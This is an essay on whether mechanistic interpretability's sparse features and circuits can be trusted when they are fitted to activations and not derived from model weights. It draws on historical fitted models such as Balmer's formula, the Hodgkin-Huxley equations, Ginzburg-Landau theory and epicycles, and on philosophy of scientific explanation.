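# Can mechanistic interpretability's circuits and features be trusted if they are not derived from a model's weights?

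## What are circuits and sparse features, and how do they relate to the weights?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. Most of its explanations describe features or circuits. A feature is a property of the input that researchers think the network represents internally, such as "this word is a surname". A circuit is a set of the network's parts, with the connections among them, that together carry out one behaviour, such as completing an acronym. Researchers have extracted millions of candidate features from large language models and traced circuits for many small tasks. They accept most of these explanations because they match what the network does, both when it runs normally and when someone alters it. Few of the explanations are derived from the network's learned numbers, called weights, and researchers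 disagree about whether that matters.

### Weights and activations

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, with a few simple nonlinear steps in between. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, also called parameters. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they stay fixed. Together with the architecture, which specifies the operations and their order, they determine everything the network computes. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes an input, so they change with every input. Pythia-70M, a small language model common in interpretability experiments, has roughly 70 million weights. Between one layer and the next, it has 512 activations for each token (a word or a piece of one).

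Most language models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, set out the standard picture. For each token the transformer keeps a running list of activations, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it:

stream after the layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

An attention head moves information between tokens. It uses its weights and the current activations to compute an attention pattern, which sets the proportion of information each token receives from each of the others. It then copies a transformed version of their activations to that token in those proportions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time. It multiplies the activations by a matrix of weights, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers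 between the two multiplications are the neurons. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

A list of 512 activations is also a point in a space of 512 dimensions. A direction in that space is an arrow of length one, which can also be written as a list of 512 numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives how far the activations point along the direction. Much of the field assumes that features correspond to directions, so that this sum indicates how strongly a feature is present. Barez and colleagues treat the assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

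### The early circuits work

The first circuits came directly from the weights. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and defined a circuit as a set of features together with the weighted connections between them in the original network. One example is a neuron that responds to curved edges in a particular orientation. The weights that link it to an earlier, cruder curve detector form a five-by-five grid, with one weight for each position in the image patch, and the strongly positive weights lie along the shape of the curve. The grid shows that the earlier neuron excites the later one wherever it fires along that arc. *Curve Circuits* (2021) used the algorithm found in the trained network to set the weights of a small network by hand, producing artificial neurons whose responses approximate those of the original neurons across a range of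 radii and orientations.

Even this work relied partly on observation. Olah and colleagues learned what the neurons represented largely by checking which images made them fire. They left many smaller weights unexplained, and they computed their grid by multiplying two layers of weights together, ignoring the ReLU between them. But their goal was still to explain the weights. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term "mechanistic interpretability" to this period, when the stated aim was to understand neurons "in terms of their weights". Many researchers now use the term for any inspection of a model's internals.

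Polysemantic neurons, which have several unrelated meanings, were already a visible obstacle in 2020. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and we can't tell those connections apart from its value.

### Superposition

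The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that this happens in very small networks. Theirs squeezes a list of feature values x into fewer dimensions with a weight matrix W, then tries to recover the list with the same matrix turned on its side:

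recovered x = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where b is a list of constants. Three features in a plane are enough to see how it works. Give each feature a direction of length one, 120 degrees from the other two, and set b to zero. The reading of one direction along another is the cosine of 120 degrees, which is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, and the network recovers 1, 0, 0 exactly. Two dimensions have held three features at no cost.

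Features interfere with each other when they are active at the same time. With two features active at value 1, each reading is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half the true value. With all three active, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning rarely active. Elhage and colleagues saw this when they trained a network with five features and two dimensions. When every feature was usually active, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger spaces can hold far more features, since the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

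The idea that superposition also explains what happens inside large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons to represent each feature separately, and that methods built on the hypothesis can return interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are sparse directions hidden in activations, one can try to recover them from a large sample of activations. This is the job of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, small network trained on the activations of the first. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied it to Pythia models. An SAE writes each activation x as

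x = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ + e

Here the f's are a fixed dictionary of directions, usually many more than x has dimensions. The c's say how much of each direction to use for this particular x, and e is whatever the sum misses. The SAE computes the c's in one step, c = ReLU(Mx + d), where M and d are weights of its own. In the version of Cunningham and colleagues the rows of M are the dictionary directions themselves. Training adjusts these numbers to make the following loss small over the sample:

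loss = ‖e‖² + α(|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |cₙ|)

The first term is the squared error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the c's to zero, and α sets the trade-off between the two. The directions must keep length one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by lengthening the f's and shrinking the c's in proportion, without making any more of the c's zero.

Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, a candidate for a feature. Cunningham and colleagues describe one latent that fires mostly on apostrophes. Removing it from the activations mainly lowers the probability the model gives to "s" coming next. The error term can be large. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) cites a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a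 tenth of the computing power.

These equations don't include the network's weights. The weights produced the activations, but the fitting procedure receives only the activations. If a different network produced the same activations at that point on the same text, the procedure would return the same dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues list this among the method's limitations, noting that an SAE describes a mechanism's inputs and outputs but not the mechanism itself, which requires further analysis.

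The field has focused more on activations than on weights, perhaps partly because 512 numbers per token are much easier to handle than 70 million weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which itself attempts to work from the weights, identifies only a small body of research that tackles them directly.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

To build a circuit from a dictionary of latents, researchers need to know how the latents in one layer affect those in the next. Tracing these effects through the MLP is difficult because a typical latent is spread over many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the resulting circuit is too large to read. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed using a transcoder to solve this problem. While an SAE reconstructs its own input, a transcoder takes the MLP's input and learns to reproduce the MLP's output, using a wide layer of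 latents of which few are active at once. Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output. The transcoder takes the place of the MLP's nonlinear computation, so researchers can calculate the remaining steps between one latent and the next by multiplication.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built the most elaborate version. Their cross-layer transcoder lets a latent fire at one layer and write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. They trained transcoders with up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Putting the latents in place of all the MLPs gives a substitute for the original network, which they call a replacement model. On a set of test prompts, the best substitute for the 18-layer model agreed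 with the original about the most likely next token half the time. (The prompts were ones that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the easy cases were out.)

For any single prompt, they can make the substitute's output match the original network's exactly. They hold the attention patterns and the factors that rescale activations between layers at the values recorded in the original network, and add the missing error back in at each point. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this match is no evidence that the two work in the same way, because the corrections guarantee it.

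An attribution graph is a map of this corrected substitute at work on one prompt. Its nodes are the active latents, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. The edge from a latent s to a later latent t has the strength

edge = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

That weight is the sum of the contributions from every linear path between the decoder vectors of s and the encoder vector of t. For example, the 18-layer model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the graph for this prompt shows three main paths. Each starts at one of the words Digital, Analytics and Group, passes through latents that promote that word's first letter, and ends at the output. Full graphs are much too large to look at, so researchers prune them, which typically removes nine nodes in ten and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph accounts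 for.

An attribution graph therefore uses weights from both the transcoder and the original network. The vectors at the two ends of an edge are transcoder weights, which are learned by fitting. The paths between them run through the original network's attention weights. The original MLP weights are absent, and the graph captures their effects only as well as the transcoder has learned to imitate them. Because the attention patterns are recorded, the graph shows what a head moved from one token to another but not why it attended there.

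The word "circuit" has broadened in meaning since 2020, when a circuit's edges were weights of the original network. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation whose edges stand for "information flow or transformation". This definition covers attribution graphs as well as an older, coarser kind of circuit whose nodes are whole attention heads and MLPs. A well-known task for studying the coarser kind is to complete "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" with "Bob". Researchers intervene on activations to find the smallest set of heads that still gets such sentences right.

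### Three kinds of justification

These methods differ in how their results are justified. An explanation is *justified by fit* if researchers accept it because it matches their observations and the results of their interventions. SAE latents and circuits of attention heads are justified by fit, and attribution graphs mostly are too. Even when the match is close and the tests are rigorous, the evidence comes only from the inputs and interventions researchers have tried, and they have to extrapolate to the rest.

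An explanation is *decomposed from the weights* if its parts add up to the network's own weights. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weight matrices of a language model with 67 million parameters into many simple matrices plus a remainder that makes the sum exact. The explanation then contains nothing foreign to the network, but many different sets of parts have the same sum, just as 10 is both 7 + 3 and 6 + 4. Braun and colleagues choose their set by training for parts of which only a few are needed on any one input.

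An explanation is *derived from the weights* if someone has shown, by stated steps, that it follows from them, with a bound on the error. We can do this for the three-feature network. Multiplying out WᵀW gives a table with 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else. So if only two features are active, with values p and q between 0 and 1, their readings are p − q/2 and q − p/2, and after the ReLU each is wrong by at most half the other's value. This holds for every such input, including untested ones. Suppose instead that someone never looks at W, feeds the network ten thousand inputs with a single active feature each, and concludes that it copies its input. That conclusion fits all ten thousand inputs perfectly but is wrong whenever two features are active.

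Few of the accepted descriptions of real language models are derived from the weights in this way. This is puzzling because anyone with a model's files has every weight exactly and can rerun any input, read any activation, and change any number to see the result, as often as they like. No one who studies a brain or a cell has anything close to this access.

Scale is one reason. Another is that one cannot tell from the weights alone which connections matter. The −0.5 entries in the small network's table are real connections between features, but they have no effect when only one feature is active. Whether they belong in an explanation depends on how often the inputs activate features together. In an informal note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) suspect that such entries are the main bottleneck for any circuit analysis that covers a whole model. Ten million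 latents have a hundred trillion pairwise connections, and checking how each one affects the model's performance is infeasible. They add that avoiding this problem was the primary motivation for attribution graphs, which cover one prompt at a time.

Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, in a joint report by researchers from several AI laboratories, compare the study of AI models to biology. The models' mechanisms emerged without anyone programming them, so understanding them is closer to natural science than to engineering. The comparison fairly describes how the field works, but biologists infer mechanisms from experiments because they have no complete specification of the organism. It is odd that interpretability researchers do the same when they have a complete specification of the network.

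## When has science relied on models that were fitted before they were derived?

Scientists have often relied on a model for years because it matched their measurements, even though they could not derive it from a deeper theory. When someone later derives such a model, or finds the mechanism behind it, we can see what the fit had established and what it had missed. A formula for the light of hydrogen, a set of equations for nerve impulses and a theory of superconductors all held up fairly well. The epicycles of ancient astronomy are usually cited as a warning against trusting a good fit, although they did better than their reputation suggests.

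### Balmer's formula for hydrogen

Glowing hydrogen gives off light at a few sharp wavelengths, called lines. By 1885 Ångström had measured four of them very exactly. Balmer, in *Note on the Spectral Lines of Hydrogen* (1885), looked for one number of which all four wavelengths were simple multiples. He found 364.56 nanometres (nm), with the multipliers 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8. If one writes 4/3 as 16/12 and 9/8 as 36/32, a pattern appears. The numerators are the squares of 3, 4, 5 and 6, and each denominator is smaller by 4:

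wavelength = 364.56 nm × n²/(n² − 4)

For n = 3 the formula gives 364.56 × 9/5 = 656.2 nm, and for n = 4 it gives 364.56 × 16/12 = 486.1 nm. All four results are within one part in 40,000 of Ångström's measurements.

Balmer had chosen both the constant and the pattern to match only four lines, so the better evidence came from lines he hadn't used. The formula gives 397.0 nm for n = 7. Balmer knew of no such line and wondered whether the formula might fail there. His colleague Hagenbach then told him that Vogel and Huggins had already measured that line, along with several more in the ultraviolet. Balmer compared the formula with five additional lines, and it matched all of them to within a tenth of a percent.

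He did less well when he extended the pattern. He suspected that the 4 was the square of a second whole number, k, and that hydrogen might have further series with k = 3, k = 4 and so on, all with the same constant. That would put the first line of the k = 3 series at 364.56 × 16/7 = 833 nm. It is actually at about 1,875 nm, because the constant changes with k. Ritz suspected the correct series and Paschen observed it in 1908, when there was still no explanation of why hydrogen should follow such a rule.

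Bohr (1913), in *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*, supplied one. He took a hydrogen atom to be a single electron circling a nucleus. Ordinary mechanics then relates the energy W needed to pull the electron away to f, the number of orbits it completes per second:

f = √2 × W√W / (πe²√m)

where e is the electron's charge and m its mass. Bohr added the assumption that the electron can settle only into orbits for which W = khf/2, where h is Planck's constant and k is a whole number. Combining the two equations gives

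W = 2π²me⁴ / (k²h²)

When the electron drops from orbit n to orbit k, the atom emits the difference in energy as light. The frequency of the light is that energy divided by h:

frequency = R × (1/k² − 1/n²), where R = 2π²me⁴/h³

Setting k = 2 and converting frequency to wavelength gives Balmer's formula. The constant in his formula, 364.56 nm, equals 4c/R, where c is the speed of light.

Bohr could now calculate R without looking at a spectrum. He got 3.1 × 10¹⁵ per second, while the spectrum gives 3.290 × 10¹⁵. He attributed the gap of about 6% to experimental errors in e, m and h. This is plausible because he used the measured ratio of charge to mass, and for a given ratio R varies with the fifth power of e, so a 1% error in e shifts R by 5%. The fitted constant was still much more precise than the derived one.

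The derivation was more useful for deciding which lines belonged to which element. Spectroscopists had credited hydrogen with some extra lines seen in the star ζ Puppis and in tubes containing hydrogen and helium. Bohr calculated that R is four times larger when one electron circles a helium nucleus, which has twice the charge of a hydrogen nucleus. Quadrupling R has the same effect as letting k and n take half-integer values in the hydrogen formula, so he assigned the lines to helium. Someone who only fitted formulas could have allowed half-integers for hydrogen, matched the lines just as well and got the wrong element. Bohr also expected series with k = 4 and k = 5. According to the magazine Spectroscopy, Brackett found the first in 1922 and Pfund the second in 1924.

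Bohr derived Balmer's formula from assumptions that were themselves justified by their fit to data. He admitted that his rule for the emission of light contradicted the accepted theory of electricity, and he adopted it because the experiments seemed to require it. His assumptions did, however, cover far more than the four spectral lines Balmer had fitted.

### The Hodgkin-Huxley equations

A nerve impulse is a brief swing in the voltage across a nerve fibre's membrane as sodium ions flow in and then potassium ions flow out. Hodgkin and Huxley worked out equations for this process in the squid's giant nerve fibre (*A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, 1952). Their data came from the voltage clamp, which holds the voltage at a chosen value while recording the current. Conductance, a measure of how easily the ions get through the membrane, is the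 current divided by the voltage that drives them.

When Hodgkin and Huxley stepped the voltage up, the potassium conductance rose slowly at first, then faster, and then levelled off. When they stepped it back, the conductance began to fall at once. They reproduced both with

potassium conductance = G × n⁴

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

where G is a constant, n lies between 0 and 1, and α and β depend only on the voltage. After a step up, n starts to rise immediately, but the fourth power of a small number is tiny, so n⁴ lags behind. On the way down n decays exponentially, and n⁴ does the same four times as fast. One way to picture this is that potassium can cross only where four particles in the membrane are all in position, with n as the chance that any one of them is.

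The sodium conductance rises and then falls even while the voltage stays constant. Hodgkin and Huxley described it as another constant times m³h, where m behaves like n and h is a separate variable that shuts the flow off.

They fitted the equations one voltage at a time. After a step of 109 millivolts, for example, n levelled off at 0.961 with a time constant of 1.05 milliseconds. This gives α = 0.961/1.05 = 0.915 per millisecond and β = (1 − 0.961)/1.05 = 0.037. They then plotted α and β against voltage and drew simple curves through the points.

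Hodgkin and Huxley then used the equations, with no further adjustment, to calculate an impulse travelling freely along a fibre. They had to guess its speed and solve the equations step by step. If the guess was wrong, the calculated voltage grew towards plus or minus infinity instead of returning to rest. The correct speed for the equations was 18.8 metres per second, and they had measured 21.2 on that fibre. The equations also reproduced the shape of the impulse and the short period afterwards when the nerve can't fire again. However, the calculated exchange of potassium ions was too large, and they could not explain why.

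This is an impressive result for a fitted model, since nobody had fitted the equations to a travelling impulse. Even so, Hodgkin and Huxley warned that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had in mind. They thought equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the nerve's behaviour equally well. Their original hypothesis, that a charged molecule carries sodium across the membrane, had already failed. It agreed reasonably well with the currents measured 0.2 milliseconds after a step, but it also implied a large outward current just before, which their experiments did not find.

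*The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels* (Catacuzzeno and Franciolini, 2022) reviews the search for the particles in Hodgkin and Huxley's model. Ions cross the membrane through proteins called channels, which Hodgkin and Huxley never mentioned. A typical potassium channel has four subunits, each with a charged segment that moves when the voltage changes, so its structure matches n⁴ rather well. Biologists recorded the tiny currents these moving charges produce more than twenty years after the equations implied that they should exist. The sodium channel also has four such sections, called domains. Three of them seem to be mainly responsible for opening it, in line with m³.

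Other parts of the proposed mechanism were wrong. Each charged segment passes through at least three states, whereas the variables n and m allow only two, and the four segments cooperate in the final step that opens the channel. Hodgkin and Huxley estimated that at least 6 elementary charges must move to let sodium through and 4.5 to let potassium through. Later estimates are 12 to 16 for both channels.

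The variable h matched the later findings least well. In the equations, it follows the voltage independently of m. But Hsu, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Regulation of Na+ channel inactivation by the DIII and DIV voltage-sensing domains*, found that the fourth domain's sensor controls when the channel shuts off and the third domain's sensor controls its recovery. The third sensor also helps open the channel, so opening and shutting off are not separate processes. Bezanilla, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Molecular Basis of Sodium Channel Inactivation*, traced the steps by which the fourth sensor's movement closes the pore and concluded that the standard "ball and chain" model needs replacing.

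The match between n⁴ and the four subunits also involved some luck. Hodgkin and Huxley noted that the measured conductance rose after a longer delay than n⁴ predicts, and that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted better. They kept the fourth because the improvement didn't seem worth the complication. If they had chosen the power by fit alone, they might well have inferred five or six particles. The extra delay probably arises because each of the four segments moves in several steps.

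Nobody has derived the equations from the atomic structure of the channels. Catacuzzeno and Franciolini think high-resolution structures of every state a channel passes through would greatly help researchers understand how channels open.

### Ginzburg-Landau theory

Superconductivity offers a much more complete derivation. Below a critical temperature, Tc, a superconductor carries current without resistance. In 1950 Ginzburg and Landau described this with a quantity Ψ that is zero in the normal metal and non-zero in the superconducting state, and that can vary from place to place. They postulated an expression for the energy, and minimising it gives

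(1/2m)(−iħ∇ − e\*A/c)²Ψ + aΨ + b|Ψ|²Ψ = 0

The first term accounts for the energy of spatial variations in Ψ and the effect of a magnetic field, which enters through A. The symbol ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and m and e\* are the mass and charge of whatever carries the current. The coefficient a is proportional to T − Tc, so it changes sign at the critical temperature. At temperatures below Tc, with no field and no spatial variation, the equation reduces to |Ψ|² = −a/b, so Ψ grows as the square root of Tc − T.

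The theory accounted for many measurements of superconductors in magnetic fields. In 1957, before anyone had derived it, Abrikosov used it to show that superconductors fall into two classes, depending on a single number, κ. Type I superconductors keep a magnetic field out until it destroys the superconductivity, while type II let it in gradually. But the theory did not explain what Ψ was, what carried the charge e\*, or why the coefficients had their particular values. In 1952 Ginzburg listed requirements that a future microscopic theory would have to meet, as Maksimov (2010) recounts in *Ginzburg–Landau and a bit on others*.

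That theory arrived in 1957, when Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer explained superconductivity by a weak attraction that binds electrons into pairs. In *Microscopic Derivation of the Ginzburg-Landau Equations in the Theory of Superconductivity* (1959), Gor'kov derived the Ginzburg-Landau equations from their theory. His retrospective, *Developing BCS ideas in the former Soviet Union* (2011), sets out the steps. He began with equations for the electrons in which a function Δ describes the pairs and must be consistent with the electrons' behaviour. Near Tc, Δ is small, so he expanded the equations in powers of Δ and A and kept the first few terms. This gave the Ginzburg-Landau equation, with Ψ proportional to Δ.

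This settled the charge e\* at 2e, because Δ describes a pair of electrons. Physicists inferred κ by multiplying e\* by the field that destroys superconductivity and by the square of the depth to which a weak field penetrates, so doubling e\* doubles the κ inferred from the same measurements.

Gor'kov could also calculate κ from the properties of the metal's electrons. For alloys in which electrons scatter often, he expressed κ in terms of the alloy's normal-state heat capacity and electrical conductivity, so physicists can predict what kind of superconductor an alloy will be before cooling it below Tc. Physicists knew type II superconductors mainly as alloys, but he correctly predicted that a pure metal, niobium, could be one too.

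The derivation also showed that the theory holds only close to Tc, because the expansion works only where Δ is small. Vagov, Shanenko and colleagues (2012), in *Extended Ginzburg-Landau formalism*, carried the expansion further and showed how its terms depend on τ = 1 − T/Tc. The standard theory gives the leading part of Ψ, which grows as τ^½, and the next correction grows as τ^(3/2), so the relative error grows in proportion to τ. The error should be roughly 1% at a temperature 1% below Tc, and there is no general reason to expect it to be small at half of Tc.

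### Epicycles

Ancient astronomers modelled a planet as moving on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves around a larger circle, the deferent. If one epicycle didn't reproduce the observations, they could add another on top of it. Ptolemy defended such constructions by arguing that if the hypotheses account for each irregularity separately, then together they will represent the truth. Whewell, the nineteenth-century historian of science, quotes this defence.

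Hanson's *The Mathematical Power of Epicyclical Astronomy* (1960) showed how little this guarantees. Each circle has a size, a starting angle and a speed, and contributes one term to a sum. With suitable choices the sum becomes a Fourier series, so by a standard theorem a finite number of circles can follow any continuous periodic path of finite length as closely as one likes. Hanson's examples include a square.

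For a point that moves around a square at a steady speed, the circles have radii in the proportions 1, 1/9, 1/25, 1/49 and so on. They turn 1, 3, 5 and 7 times per circuit, in alternating directions. With four circles, the error never exceeds 5% of the distance from the centre to a corner. Twenty circles reduce it to about 1%. Since the method can fit a square orbit, which no planet has, a good fit to a real orbit is only weak evidence that the circles exist.

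Ptolemy's own models were more constrained than this suggests. They used few circles and predicted well, including for lunar eclipses. They also used an equant, a point off the centre of the circle from which the planet's motion appears uniform. *Astronomia Ova* (2026) notes that this gives nearly the same motion as Kepler's ellipses when the eccentricity (how far an orbit departs from a circle) is small. According to *A Historical Method Approach to Teaching Kepler's 2nd law* (2020), the equant is accurate only to first order in the eccentricity, and to about 40 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree) at an eccentricity of 0.2. The error grows with the square of the eccentricity, so it should be about 8 arcminutes for Mars, whose eccentricity is 0.09. Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars were accurate to 2 arcminutes, which was enough to reveal the error.

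Astronomers could have kept using circles even after these observations. *Epicycles, eccentrics, and ellipses* (1985) calculates that one or two more epicycles would have matched Tycho's accuracy, and argues that astronomers of the time had the mathematics to add them. Kepler gave up circles partly because he wanted an astronomy based on physical causes.

Newton's law of gravitation later explained why a few circles had worked so well. *Copernicus's epicycles from Newton's gravitational force law via linear perturbation theory* (2008) gives the derivation. For an orbit of radius 1 and small eccentricity ε, the law gives a large circle centred 3ε/2 from the Sun, plus one epicycle of radius ε/2 that turns twice as fast. An astronomer fitting circles has to find the offset, the radius and the speed separately, whereas Newton's law fixes all three once ε is known and also rules out square orbits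 around the Sun.

*Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov* argues that astronomers fitting epicycles had been building up the Fourier series of an ellipse one coefficient at a time, and that their work eventually allowed Kepler to recognise the ellipse. It disputes the usual story that Kepler overthrew the epicycles.

### What the cases have in common

All these models predicted things they had not been fitted to, such as Balmer's ultraviolet lines, the speed of a nerve impulse and Ptolemy's eclipses. Such predictions are good evidence that a model will work again in similar conditions, but weaker evidence that its parts exist. The voltage-clamp data supported n⁴ and m³h in the same way, and only later work on the channels showed that the exponent 4 corresponded to something in the membrane and that h, as a process independent of m, did not.

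Where scientists later derived the fitted models, they kept most of the equations and tied the constants to other measurements. The derivations also corrected ideas about how far the models could be extended, whether to another series of lines, another element or a lower temperature. The fitted models helped theorists by showing what a derivation had to reproduce.

Most circuits and sparse features have not yet been derived from weights, and a dictionary with millions of latents has far more adjustable numbers than any of these historical models. But interpretability researchers already have the weights, whereas Balmer could not have derived his formula in 1885 because nobody had discovered the electron or Planck's constant.

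## What must a fitted model do to count as an explanation?

Ptolemy predicted eclipses well, but few people today would say he explained them. An explanation shows why something happens, and philosophers of science disagree about what a model needs to do that. Some require it to follow from a deeper theory, or at least to have parts that correspond to parts of the real mechanism. Others think models can explain without such a link, since most sciences have never reduced their laws to physics. Philosophers also disagree about how much a good fit proves.

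### Derivation and mapping

Ernest Nagel set the strictest standard in *The Structure of Science* (1961). For him, one theory reduces to another when its laws follow logically from the other's laws. Because the two theories usually use different terms, the deduction also needs bridge laws to connect them. Kinetic theory, for example, treats a gas as N moving molecules and gives

pressure × volume = 2/3 × N × (average kinetic energy of a molecule)

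Temperature doesn't appear here, so we need the bridge law

average kinetic energy of a molecule = 3/2 × k × temperature

where k is a constant. Substituting the second equation into the first gives the ideal gas law, pressure × volume = N × k × temperature. In a language model, the deeper theory would be the architecture and the weights. A bridge law might equate "the model has recognised a surname" with some condition on its activations.

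Paul Feyerabend objected that older laws often can't follow from newer ones because the two contradict each other. In Galileo's law, a falling body accelerates at a constant rate, but in Newton's theory its acceleration grows as it nears the Earth. Kenneth Schaffner replied that it is enough to derive a corrected law and show that it is close to the old one. Over a fall of 100 metres, the Newtonian acceleration changes by about 3 parts in 100,000, so Galileo's law is excellent near the ground but poor for something falling from the distance of the Moon. This kind of derivation also gives the old law's error and range of validity, which is why an explanation derived from the weights needs a bound on its error.

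Even a perfect derivation may explain very little. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that every network already has a trivial derivation, which lists each step of its computation on one input. This list formally proves that the network gives its output for that input, but it is far too long to help anyone understand why.

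Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, ask for less than a deduction. They hold that a model in neuroscience explains only if there is a plausible mapping between its elements and the elements of the mechanism. One of their test cases is the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model of finger movements. When people wag both index fingers in opposite phase and gradually speed up, the fingers suddenly switch to moving in phase. The model describes the phase difference φ between them by

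dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Opposite phase means φ = π. Near that value, a small deviation grows at the rate a − 4b, so the pattern is stable as long as b is more than a quarter of a. The ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up, and when it drops below 1/4, the fingers switch out of the pattern. The model fits the experiments well, but a and b don't stand for any particular muscle or nerve. Kaplan and Craver therefore hold that the model describes the switch without explaining it.

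By this standard, a circuit of attention heads starts with an advantage because the heads are parts of the network being explained. A transcoder's latents belong to a different network, so someone who uses them as an explanation has to show what they correspond to in the original.

### The case for autonomy

Jerry Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) is the classic argument against requiring reduction. Economists have laws about money, but money can be coins, banknotes or entries in a ledger, which have nothing interesting in common physically. A bridge law linking "money" to physics would be an endless list of alternatives, and substituting it into an economic law wouldn't produce anything physicists would recognise as a law. Fodor concluded that economics and psychology can have good laws of their own even though every event they cover is physical.

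Jaegwon Kim was puzzled about why the instances of a kind should all behave alike if they have nothing in common underneath. Jade, for example, is two minerals, and what we learn from samples of one needn't hold for the other. One answer is selection. People only keep using something as money if it works as money, whatever it is made of. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, describes regularities that persist because selection favours them, much as birds' wings respect aerodynamics without containing its principles. Training is also a kind of selection, since it favours weights that produce the right outputs, however they do it. Two networks trained on the same task may therefore share a high-level description without sharing any weights. But because training selects for outputs, it gives us more reason to expect regularities in what networks do than in how they store information.

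Other philosophers defend autonomy by looking at how scientists build models. Nancy Cartwright, Towfic Shomar and Mauricio Suárez (1995) argued that theories are tools for building models, and that good models often don't follow from theory. Their example was the London brothers' 1935 model of superconductors. Ordinary electromagnetism implies that a material without resistance keeps whatever magnetic field is already inside it, but experiments had shown that superconductors push the field out. The Londons wrote down an equation that described this behavior. Steven French and James Ladyman objected that theory guided the brothers more than Cartwright and her colleagues admit. Perhaps it did, but the equation still went beyond what electromagnetism implied.

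*Models as Mediators* (Morgan and Morrison, 1999) argues that scientists assemble models from theory, data and other sources, so a model is partly independent of both theory and data and can be used to investigate them. This independence is useful because a model that followed entirely from a theory could never reveal anything the theory had left out. But it also lets a modeller add whatever improves the fit, as astronomers could with epicycles, so the freely chosen parts need tests of their own. In an SAE, the numbers come from the activations, but researchers supply the assumption that features are sparse directions. The method will express activations in terms of sparse directions whether or not the network uses them.

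Robert Batterman and Collin Rice (2014) went further and argued that a model can explain a system it hardly resembles. In their main example, identical particles hop around a hexagonal grid and collide according to a few simple rules. No real fluid is like this, yet the particles flow through a pipe just as water does, fastest in the middle. Batterman and Rice think such a *minimal model* explains the flow because physicists can show that the molecular details make no difference to it. *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (Ross 2014) uses their account against Kaplan and Craver. Neurons with very different molecules can start firing in the same way, and one simple equation describes them all. *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (Chirimuuta 2014) also challenges the mapping requirement, using computations that recur across the brain.

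Marc Lange replied to Batterman and Rice that the grid and the water do share some features, such as the conservation of momentum, and that these provide the explanation. If so, the mapping requirement still holds, but at a coarser level. Batterman and Rice had anticipated this reply. They argued that a list of shared features doesn't explain why those features matter and the others don't, and that explaining this requires showing that the other details are irrelevant.

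I find the need for this demonstration more important than who wins the argument.

We can treat a minimal model as independent of the lower level only when someone has shown, starting from that level, that the omitted details don't matter. Nobody has shown this for features and circuits in general. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists three assumptions that many interpretability researchers make: activations encode features, layers combine the features in circuits, and the circuits implement algorithms that people can understand. It proposes that a theory of how networks learn could make these assumptions precise.

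James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) argues that an explanation tells us what would have happened if things had been different, and that it must remain true when we intervene. This test needs no deeper theory. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. Hooke's law correctly gives the force on a spring when we stretch it ourselves, and people could use it to explain how springs behave long before anyone could derive it from the forces between atoms.

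However, stability depends on which interventions we try. Hooke's law fails if we stretch the spring too far, and any explanation of a network will presumably fail if we set its activations to extreme values. Woodward required stability only over some range of interventions, and the wider the range, the better the explanation. In neural networks, it is harder to meet the condition that an intervention should change its target without affecting the outcome by another route. When features overlap, as they do in superposition, changing one can also change the readings of others.

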